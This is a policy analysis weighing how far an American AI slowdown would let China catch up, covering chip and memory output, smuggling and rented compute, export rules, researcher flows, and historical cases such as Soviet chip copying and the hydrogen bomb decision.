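Memory is currently an even tighter constraint. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing a kind of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

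The United States can deny China the best chips, but it needs help from the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. It has some leverage over them because American law covers many foreign products made with American software or tools. These restrictions don't require American AI models to keep improving quickly, so Washington could slow its own developers and still deny China those chips.

### What China produces

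Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are nearly seven times as fast on average, so Huawei's output would match the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Nvidia's would match that of 23 million. At the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, its share would be 6 per cent. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate of 1 to 2 per cent.

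Huawei needs foreign memory to make even this many chips. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before an American ban in December 2024 or smuggled in afterwards. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

China's memory production should then grow quickly, but Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte should grow too. Counting only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, which makes its output almost 200 times as large. In 2028 it should have 11 times as much memory and get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, which would make its output about 100 times as large. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home that year, it would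 reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

The shortage is evident at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Epoch AI studied the site in November, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The researchers used satellite pictures of the cooling units to estimate how much heat they could remove, and from that the power supply. They used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Epoch AI estimated that the site has 286 megawatts of capacity and about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

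The size of the site's electrical substation and backup generators roughly supports this indirect estimate. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of electricity as Chinese chips, so a Chinese data centre with the same power supply as an American one would have about 40 per cent of the compute. China has spare electricity to make up for this. Heffernan, who believes energy will decide the contest, estimates that all the chips Huawei has made since 2025 could use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity.

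Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest systems link up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. Distant chips exchange data more slowly, though, and the software needed to manage this is still immature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete the training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

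More recently, the delivery company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as unverified. If it is true, Chinese chips can train large models, but it would not show that China has enough of them to keep up with the United States.

### Chips that China buys, smuggles and rents

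The Institute for Progress expects about 65 per cent of China's AI compute at the end of 2027 to come from chips designed in America. Some of these chips are bought legally. In 2026, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the export limits, according to 80,000 Hours. The US government also approved sales of the H200, a stronger chip, but the Chinese government has largely kept it out to help Chinese chipmakers. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The American advantage therefore depends on policies that either government could change.

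Chip smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute at the time. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is one reason estimates of China's total compute vary so much.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries without importing anything. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to fly home with the finished model. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute but a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models, because they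 sit in larger clusters.

A US rule introduced in mid-November would stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing limits, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls. Suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre outside the United States will give a Chinese company more computing power than about 760 H100s. Operators of existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

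ChinaTalk estimates that every tenth of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops would delay China's supply of frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping about half would therefore delay it by roughly six months. The delay in AI capability would probably be shorter.

Some effects may already be visible. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has said that its model training will slow. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, the time between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign compute. Smaller developers will probably suffer most, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips to fall back on.

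But the rule exempts chips that only run recommendation systems, which could be a large loophole for ByteDance, and it does not yet cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department wants to enforce it. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group says strict enforcement and a deal with China are both possible, but expects something in between.

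### When Chinese chips might be enough

The bank UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI chips in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese memory. Both forecasts could come true, because China could make nearly all its own AI chips and still have far fewer than it wants.

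China would take much longer to match American production. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, on optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. AI Futures Project thought that strictly enforced export controls, extended to key equipment and components, could keep China from becoming self-sufficient in chips until the late 2030s.

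A major uncertainty is when China will have its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. CSIS mentioned reports that Huawei was testing one and hoped to manufacture chips with it in volume by 2027, while Epoch AI does not expect such machines until after 2030. A slowdown of a year or less would almost certainly end before Chinese chips could replace American ones.

### Whether one well-supplied developer is enough

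CSIS argues that China needs only one developer with enough chips to match the leading American developers, so national totals are the wrong measure. When CSIS made its projections for 2025, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips. It thought China could match that by pooling its chips, and might keep up as clusters grew to several hundred thousand.

The newer figures give this argument some support. ChinaTalk says that Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly as much compute as Chinese companies now rent for frontier work. That is about a quarter of IFP's estimate for China as a whole, so if Beijing gave one company a quarter of the country's AI chips, that company could have about as much compute as Anthropic had then.

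But Chinese companies would find it difficult to pool their chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that they would have to concentrate their chips more than any American developer does, while competing fiercely with each other. The chips are also of many kinds and spread across many places, including foreign data centres that Beijing does not control. Few sites in China are much larger than Horinger, which has less than a tenth of the compute that Anthropic was using.

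CSIS expects pooling to stop working once a single model needs millions of chips, perhaps by 2030. An American slowdown could postpone that point. If American companies stopped increasing the size of their training runs, the compute a Chinese developer needed to match them would stop growing too.

### Where the researchers are

The United States has less of an advantage in training AI researchers than in employing them. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours. Many then moved to the United States, where people of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of top AI researchers in 2025, according to Qian.

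Most Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions stay there. Qian cites research that followed 100 who were working at them in 2019, and 87 were still there in 2025. That is a loss of about 2.3 per cent a year, and some of those who left may have gone to countries other than China. If the 100 were a random sample, the true share who stayed was probably between 79 and 92 per cent.

The study doesn't cover people who never left China, and 80,000 Hours says more top graduates are now staying there. The study also cannot show what established researchers would do if American companies slowed down, because those companies were growing quickly throughout the period it covers.

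Pay is one reason to stay in America. Qian says Chinese developers pay about an eighth of what American ones do. By Anson Ho's figure, American developers pay junior researchers only about twice what DeepSeek does. Shares in the company and very high pay for senior staff may explain most of the difference between the two figures. Researchers also want chips for their experiments. A Shanghai investor told Hindustan Times that Chinese engineers might leave the country if the new controls left them without enough computing power.

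DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet it stayed within months of the frontier. Headcount is therefore a poor measure of what a developer can do, and if a few dozen of the right people moved, it could matter more than the averages suggest.

### What could move abroad

No frontier developer has left a country to escape a slowdown, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen. But the current distribution of chips and the reach of American law show what would be easy or hard about leaving.

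Computing power would be hard to move quickly. Countries other than the United States and China, including Britain, France and the Gulf states, have together received only about a fifth of new AI compute since 2022, and their customers already use it. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer is far too small for a company the size of Anthropic. New data centres would take a year or more to build, and chips for them are scarce. Amazon says it will not be able to meet demand for computing this year or next, so American customers would probably buy many of the chips that a slower developer gave up.

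American companies could expand abroad if they had time. The November rule does not ban American chips in allied countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company that moved its headquarters to London or Paris would lose this exemption. The rule also restored licence requirements for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so the US government could stop a developer from moving its chips to the Gulf.

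The current rule would not stop an American developer from training a frontier model in Britain, because its restrictions apply only to customers from China and other restricted countries. A slowdown law would have to cover foreign work explicitly. It could apply to American companies and their subsidiaries wherever they operate, as American sanctions on Cuba and Iran do. This would cover Google DeepMind in London, but not a new British company that hired DeepMind's staff.

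Washington could regulate such a company through its chips. Under the November rule, the owner of a foreign data centre needs permission to start serving a restricted customer with chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers companies that train models for restricted customers. A slowdown law could use the same method to restrict training above a certain size, whoever did it.

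It is less clear whether courts would accept this. BIS previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules, and asked Congress for a law to change that, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Congress could settle the matter by passing such a law. Allied governments might still resent American limits on what their own companies could train, and the United States needs those governments to stop machines and memory from reaching China.

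Money and people could move faster than chips. Investors could put more into Mistral or a new company in London within weeks, though either company would then have to wait for chips. American researchers could take jobs abroad unless a law stopped them. One precedent is the rule that, since 2022, has required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. A similar law would not bind foreign researchers who had left the country, unless they were permanent residents.

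We can only guess how many researchers would leave the United States. If a slowdown tripled the rate at which Chinese-origin researchers left American institutions, about a fifth of them would be gone after three years. They would take with them knowledge of which experiments had failed. Mild limits would give researchers little reason to leave, since American companies would still have the most chips and offer the highest pay. A halt of several years would give them a stronger reason, especially those who joined a company to build more capable models.

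Chinese companies might be able to use American chips without importing them. If a halt left American data centres with spare capacity, their owners would want new customers, and the November rule does not yet stop Chinese companies from renting chips there.

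## How fast countries caught up on earlier general-purpose technologies

Countries now begin to use a new technology within a few years of its invention, whereas in the nineteenth century many took many decades. Learning to make the most advanced version usually takes much longer. Followers in chemicals and semiconductors needed roughly ten to forty years to overtake the leader, and the Soviet Union never did. The time countries took to start using earlier technologies suggests how quickly existing AI models will spread. The histories of particular industries are a better guide to whether China could build stronger models on its own.

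### How economists measure adoption lags

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated that this lag averaged 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries.

Nobody recorded the first use of most technologies in most countries, so the two economists inferred it from how use grew later. In their model, use grows fastest just after a technology arrives. Simplified, the equation is:

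log of use = country's level + common trend + b × ln(years since adoption) + effect of income

The third term adds about b/10 to a country's growth in the tenth year after adoption, but only b/100 in the hundredth. If steamship tonnage is still climbing steeply in one country and has flattened in another, the first country probably adopted steamships later. Comin and Hobijn estimated b and the trend from American data, then looked for the adoption date that best fitted the curve for each of the other countries.

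A 2008 version of the paper, in which Comin and Hobijn found an average lag of 47 years, gives steam and motor ships as an example. The estimated adoption dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria, which are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years after an American steamboat patent of 1788. Individual dates can be far from accurate. Japanese owners were running steamships decades before 1901, and the model fits Japan's figures badly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of the country's merchant fleet. Comin and Hobijn also discarded about a third of their estimates, mostly because these implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

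The averages are more reliable, and they fell steadily, by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. Half the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. Some of this fall may occur because the data end in 2003, too early to include long lags for recent technologies such as the internet. But lags fell at almost the same rate among technologies invented before 1950, for which this problem is much smaller.

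Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the method to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and clean energy, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 study for the World Intellectual Property Organization. Lags averaged 41 years and ranged from 117 years for mechanical spindles to two for 4G mobile networks. Some recent technologies also spread slowly. Solar power took 56 years on average and electric cars 37, probably because both stayed expensive for decades.

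### Arrival and intensity of use

A technology can reach a country early and still be rare there, so *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) measures both when 25 technologies arrived in 139 countries (the extensive margin) and how much people used them once they had arrived (the intensive margin).

A country can trail the leader in telephones by getting them later or by installing fewer of them. If it gets them 20 years later but then installs as many lines as the leader did at the same stage, allowing for income, its adoption curve has the same shape as the leader's, and the 20-year delay matters less as time passes. A country that gets telephones in the same year as the leader but only ever installs a third as many lines for its income never closes the gap. The average country got telephones 49 years after their invention and used them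 about a third as intensively as Western countries did.

The table shows some of Comin and Mestieri's estimates, converted to percentages of the Western level. "Western" means 17 rich countries, including Japan, and the averages include these countries.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Average intensity of use (West = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75 |
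| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 years | 72 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 years | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47 |

Newer technologies reached countries sooner after their invention, and the difference in arrival times between Western and other countries narrowed. For each later year of invention, the lag before a technology arrived was about 1.1 per cent shorter outside the West and 0.8 per cent shorter within it. But the gap in how intensively people used technologies widened. Outside the West, intensity of use fell by about 0.5 per cent relative to the Western level for each later year of invention, so people there would use a technology invented in 1950 about 40 per cent less intensively, relative to the West, than one invented in 1850. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the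 two trends together account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820.

Mobile networks may be an exception to this pattern. Fink and colleagues put the intensity of 4G in developing countries at 135 per cent of the level in advanced ones, but their figure is based on how many people live within range of a 4G network, not how many use it. Measuring access to AI has a similar problem, because a country where everyone can open a chatbot may still do little with it.

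### Using a technology and making it

All these lags measure how long a country took to start using a technology, whether or not it could make it. Nigeria could adopt steamships by buying them, and the data count a ship the same way wherever it was built. In the 2008 estimates, Hong Kong and Singapore both adopted personal computers 14 years after their invention, but this does not show that either could have designed the processors inside them.

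Use and production may still be connected. Japan adopted steamships about as late as Latin American countries did, but it adopted twentieth-century technologies about as fast as the United States. It began using the blast oxygen furnace, an important steelmaking process, five years earlier than other rich countries on average. South Korea and Taiwan also went from very long adoption lags to short ones as they industrialised. *Technology Diffusion and Postwar Growth* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that the countries that gained most ground on the United States after 1945 had also sped up their adoption of new technologies. People who use a technology learn something about making it, though the causation may also run the other way.

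Studying particular industries is a better way to find out how quickly followers learn to produce at the frontier. Two older ideas about catching up help explain why the results differ so much.

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in 1952 that latecomers have advantages. They can buy the best existing machines without repeating the failures that came before them. He thought the further behind a country was when it began to industrialise, the faster its industry would grow and the bigger its factories would be. A latecomer that lacked something Britain had started with, such as plentiful private capital, could find a substitute. In Germany large banks supplied the money, and in Russia the state did. Bahrami Moghadam, in *Adaptation from the Core, Emerging from the Periphery*, applies the idea to China, which had a great deal of foreign technology and experience to learn from.

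The poorest countries generally don't grow fastest, even though they have the most technology to borrow. The economist Moses Abramovitz argued in 1986 that catching up also requires "social capability", by which he meant technical skills, education, and institutions that can finance and run large businesses. In his view, countries catch up fastest when they are "technologically backward but socially advanced". He also noted that growth from catching up slows as countries close the gap, because they have less left to borrow.

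Adoption data support Abramovitz's condition. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries rank in much the same order across technologies, which suggests that lasting features of a country matter a lot for adoption. They also found that differences between countries in their use of a typical technology shrank by 4 per cent a year, a rate that would halve them in about 17 years.

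### Germany and the United States overtake Britain

Britain led the first industrial revolution but lost its lead in several of the industries that followed. It had a head start in synthetic dyes because William Perkin, a chemistry student in London, discovered a purple one in 1856 and was soon selling it. But by about 1880 Germany was the leading producer, and by 1913 its companies made more than three quarters of the world's synthetic dyes.

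The German companies began by copying British and French dyes, which was easy because Germany had no national patent law until 1877. They got ahead because German universities trained far more chemists, and companies such as Bayer and BASF employed them in research laboratories. BASF worked on artificial indigo for about 17 years before it started selling the dye in 1897. Some of the expertise had come from London, where Perkin's teacher, the German chemist August Hofmann, taught until he returned home in 1865.

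In electricity, Britain again did much of the early science. Michael Faraday showed in 1831 how to generate a current with a moving magnet, and London and New York both got public power stations in 1882. But by 1913, American and German companies dominated the manufacture of electrical equipment. British law had encouraged small local power suppliers, and London had about 65 of them, working at ten different frequencies. British manufacturers therefore had less reason than General Electric in America or Siemens in Germany to develop large standard machines.

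British engineers also built the best machine tools (machines that cut and shape metal parts) in the early nineteenth century. American gunmakers then developed specialised tools that made parts uniform enough to fit any gun of the same model. A British government committee toured American factories in 1854, and Britain bought American machines for its rifle works at Enfield, so copying the machines was not difficult. But American manufacturers had more reason to use them, because they had a larger market for standard products and fewer craftsmen to fit parts by hand. They soon applied the new tools to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. America's total output passed Britain's in the 1870s, and its output per person passed Britain's in the early 1900s.

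Britain had not held back in any of these industries. The followers passed it because they had more of what the next stage required, whether chemists, customers or room for large systems. A follower that relies only on borrowed ideas has no such advantage.

### The Soviet Union copies American chips

American engineers invented the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one piece of silicon, in 1958 and 1959. In 1962 the Soviet government decided to build a centre for microelectronics at Zelenograd, near Moscow. The country had excellent physicists, but officials told its engineers to copy American chips exactly, and spies helped supply the chips. A 1985 CIA study, described in Chris Miller's history *Chip War* (2022), found that the Soviet Union regularly produced working copies of Intel and Motorola chips about five years after the originals.

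The number of transistors on a leading chip doubled about every two years, so the Soviet Union's five-year lag amounted to an almost sixfold difference in transistor count. Soviet engineers waited for a finished American chip before they began copying it, so they would have remained behind even if they had copied it perfectly.

An engineer can learn a chip's design by examining it, but not how to manufacture it. Manufacturing requires extremely pure materials, precise machines and long experience of what causes defects. Western export controls made the machines and materials hard for the Soviet Union to get. Soviet factories also had few civilian customers, so they made fewer chips and got less practice. The Soviet Union had scientific talent and access to designs, but it lacked other parts of what Abramovitz called social capability, especially companies that had to satisfy demanding customers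 or lose them.

If American chipmakers had stopped designing new chips, Soviet factories would have run out of designs to copy after about five years, and Soviet engineers had little practice designing better chips themselves.

### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan also started with American technology, but it paid for much of it. The company that became Sony obtained a licence for the transistor in 1953 and was selling transistor radios two years later. Intel began selling DRAM, a kind of computer memory, in 1970. From 1976 to 1980, the Japanese government and five companies shared the cost of research into making more advanced chips. Japanese companies passed American ones in sales of memory chips in the early 1980s and of all chips in 1986.

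Japanese memory chips were cheap and failed less often than American ones. Japanese companies could also borrow cheaply to build factories. According to the IMF (2024), many people at the time feared that Japan would use its dominance of industries such as semiconductors and consumer electronics to become the leading economic power. But American companies regained the lead in total chip sales in 1993, helped by processors and other chips in which design mattered more than it did in memory.

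South Korea caught up with Japan in memory chips. In 1983, several years after its competitors began selling similar chips, Samsung announced its first modern DRAM, which used a design licensed from the American company Micron. Samsung hired Korean engineers who had worked in the United States and kept building factories during slumps, when Japanese companies cut back. By 1992 it was the largest DRAM maker in the world.

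Taiwan took longer to catch up in chipmaking. A government research institute licensed an ageing manufacturing process from the American company RCA in 1976 and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. In 1987 Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC to manufacture chips that other companies designed. TSMC's best process overtook Intel's in about 2018, 42 years after the RCA licence. By then TSMC had many customers who needed the most advanced chips, and their orders paid for new factories.

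Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, unlike the Soviet Union, could buy licences and machines, sell to American customers and employ people who had learned the work in America. They overtook the United States in memory and manufacturing, but American companies kept their lead in designing processors. China today has money, engineers and a huge market, as these successful followers did or came to have, but like the Soviet Union it cannot buy the best machines.

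### Whether complex technologies have become harder to copy

Gerschenkron was writing about railways and steelworks. Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that the advantages of backwardness have shrunk for advanced weapons because these have become vastly more complex. They compare Germany's imitation of HMS Dreadnought, a British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, with China's imitation of the American F-22 stealth fighter. Britain completed the Dreadnought in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship by 1909. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the F-22, and Gilli and Gilli doubted that it was as good.

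In a stealth fighter, the shape, engines, sensors and software all affect each other, so engineers can't copy them one at a time. Much of the knowledge needed to build one is also tacit, meaning teams acquire it through practice and can't fully explain it. War on the Rocks' *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, by the same two scholars, quotes former US Defense Secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

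Stealth is a good test of how fast countries catch up because so much of the theory was public. A Soviet physicist explained in a journal in 1962 how to reduce radar reflections, and American engineers later published more. Russia and China examined an American stealth aircraft lost over Serbia in the 1990s, and China spent years trying to steal more secrets. According to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the United States still had no rival in stealth.

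The argument is weaker for simpler weapons. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) says that many industrial countries can build cruise and ballistic missiles, and that whether they do seems to depend more on norms than on difficulty. Imitation has also worked better overall than the example of stealth suggests. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), a report by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, attributes most of China's current military capabilities to its absorption of foreign technology. MITRE agrees that advanced systems are hard to copy, but quotes a Pentagon assessment that China was at or near the frontier in many technologies. In December 2024, two new Chinese stealth aircraft appeared in public test flights. Nobody outside China knows how good they are, but the 12-year delay with the earlier generation of aircraft may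 not recur.

### Jeffrey Ding's case for adoption over invention

A country can also gain more from a technology than the country that invented it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding developed this argument in a doctoral thesis, Ding (2021), and the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding thinks a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do. The usual theory is that it rises by dominating innovation in a few new industries and collecting the profits.

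In the first industrial revolution, Britain spread machinery widely because it had many practical engineers, some of whom learned their trade at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes. In the second, Germany had the best chemical industry, but the United States gained more by using machine tools throughout manufacturing. In the third, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry, while American companies used computers across the economy and productivity grew quickly in the 1990s. Ding thinks the common factor is a system that trains large numbers of ordinary engineers, not just a few brilliant ones. Ding also tests statistically, across many countries, whether training in software engineering helped them to computerise.

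Ding's critics accept much of the history but doubt how far it can guide policy. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of his book and his reply. Daniel Drezner objects that people recognise a general-purpose technology only afterwards, and that governments rarely plan for effects that take decades. Ding answers that researchers can spot such technologies earlier, for instance by counting the fields whose patents mention them. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask for a way to tell in advance which training systems will work, since otherwise the only evidence that a system was good or bad is whether it succeeded. They also think Ding pays too little attention to politicians who block a technology and to countries' dependence on foreign suppliers.

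David Kang, another of the reviewers, has a simpler explanation, that Japan did not overtake the United States because it had far fewer people. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it could have an equally large economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that Japan was a serious challenger, because in the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output 71 per cent. But Ding also says that Japan had about half of America's population, and half the people producing 85 per cent as much each would make an economy only about 43 per cent as large. The two percentages must therefore use different measures, probably purchasing power for output per person and market exchange rates for total output. By the first measure, Japan's economy was never close to the size of America's, which supports Kang's explanation.

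Kang's objection weakens the Japanese case more than the other two. Even in that case, it explains why Japan's economy stayed smaller but doesn't explain, as Ding's theory does, why American productivity growth sped up in the 1990s.

If Ding is right, a country that fell a few months behind in frontier AI would lose less than Bessent fears, as long as its businesses kept adopting AI. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to adopt it, because it has a broader base of AI engineers. He also says in ChinaFile's *The U.S. May Be Overstating China’s Technological Prowess* that AI's largest military effects will probably take decades, as electricity's did. This seems less plausible for hacking, where a new model can be useful as soon as it is finished. There is also a more general doubt about the comparison. Electricity's spread depended on people rebuilding their factories around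 it, but Wei and Solingen suggest that AI might drive its own spread by replacing workers and copying itself.

### What is different about AI

The software side of AI is easier to copy than almost any technology discussed above. Soviet engineers who had an Intel chip still had to learn to manufacture it, but a downloaded copy of an open-weight model works as well as the original on suitable chips. Developers can also often tell within days whether a copied method works on a small model, while an aircraft designer may wait years for a prototype to fly.

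AI research involves tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a large training run stable, but DeepSeek released a rival to OpenAI's o1 within about four months. Methods of this kind are more like the Dreadnought, which other navies soon copied, than the stealth fighter.

Gilli and Gilli's argument fits chips much better. The most advanced lithography machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in several countries, and factory staff hold much of the skill in using it. South Korea led the memory chip market nine years after making its first modern memory chip, and TSMC passed Intel about 31 years after its founding. Both could buy foreign machines. China has far more money and engineers than either had, but it must also learn to make the machines.

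The growth of training runs makes the shortage of chips harder to overcome. While the largest runs were growing four- or fivefold a year, a country that doubled its computing power each year would have had a shrinking share of what a frontier model required. It would have started to catch up only if the growth of the largest runs had fallen below twofold a year.

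## What happened when a leading country held back

American chipmakers kept advancing while the Soviet Union copied them, so this case doesn't show what a follower does when the leader slows down. More direct evidence comes from five technologies that the United States gave up, restricted or seriously considered not pursuing. Other countries' responses ranged from joining the pause to secretly building a much larger programme.

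### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1955

The United States came close to holding back on the hydrogen bomb but decided to go ahead. Soviet records opened after the Cold War show how Moscow reacted to each American step.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists, above all Edward Teller, wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". A hydrogen bomb uses the explosion of an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to fuse light ones. It can be about 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs of 1945.

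The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. In October the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised against an all-out effort, though it thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

Six members wanted an unconditional promise never to build the bomb, because it might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought that even without inspections, instruments would probably detect the test a country needed before it had a usable weapon. All eight also wanted more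 work on ordinary atomic bombs.

President Truman rejected their advice and announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. Soviet officials had had recommendations for their own programme since mid-1949 but put off a decision until that day, according to *The Race Accelerates*, a history by Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb. They met within four days and ordered a bomb on 26 February. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that Lavrenti Beria, who ran the nuclear project, wrote to Stalin that the weapon would be difficult and expensive, but that the Soviet Union needed it because the Americans would have it.

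Truman's announcement probably brought the Soviet order forward, though the timing may be partly a coincidence. Holloway says that Beria had been preoccupied with the atomic bomb, which a hydrogen bomb needs as its trigger. But the atomic bomb had worked in August 1949, and Beria waited another five months.

It did not start Soviet research, however. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* traces that research to 1945, when spies reported American interest in a hydrogen bomb. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb, gave a Soviet agent a detailed description of Teller's early design. Three months later the Soviet government ordered a study of its own. One of the scientists it recruited, Andrei Sakharov, soon thought of a different design, the "Layer Cake", without seeing the spies' reports.

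The Soviet Union tested its Layer Cake bomb in August 1953. The yield was 400 kilotons, about 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. American experts long dismissed the design as a dead end, but Wellerstein and Geist (2017) argue in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that it was a useful weapon and a step towards the later Soviet design. The Soviet programme therefore had an original idea to pursue, regardless of what the Americans did.

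Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better design in 1951. In this design, radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate fusion stage, which can be made almost as large as designers like. The United States first tested it in November 1952, producing a 10-megaton explosion. A more practical version, code-named Bravo, produced 15 megatons in March 1954.

According to Goncharov, Bravo led Soviet scientists to the same design by elimination. They had just concluded that the design they got from Fuchs could not work, and they knew that the Layer Cake could not produce so large an explosion, which left only a two-stage bomb. They had sketched one in January, but had expected gas rather than radiation to compress the second stage, and doubted that it would work. Within weeks of Bravo, they worked out that radiation could compress it.

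The Soviet Union tested its first two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the first American test of such a design. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) points out that many Americans put the Soviet lag at only ten months because they counted the Layer Cake, an earlier and simpler Soviet design.

Some physicists have suspected that the Soviet Union learned the design by analysing fallout from the American tests. Holloway doubts it, because Soviet scientists told their leaders in November 1955 that they did not know whether the Americans had had the same idea. They had probably learned mainly that a much better bomb was possible. Yao Shunyu described Chinese AI developers as gaining similar confidence from American successes.

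Sakharov thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have taken it for a trick or stupidity and gone ahead either way. Drell reports in *Andrei Sakharov and the Nuclear Danger* that Sakharov also recalled having "no doubts" that a Soviet superweapon was vital. Sakharov knew the programme from the inside, but in 1950 he was a young theorist who took no part in the leaders' decisions. Their delay until Truman's announcement suggests that they cared more about what the Americans did than he realised.

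In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York imagined two histories in which the United States held back from developing the hydrogen bomb, as its advisers recommended, and the Soviet Union carried on. In the more likely one, without the stimulus of American tests, Soviet scientists did not test a two-stage bomb until 1957 or 1958, two or three years later than they actually did.

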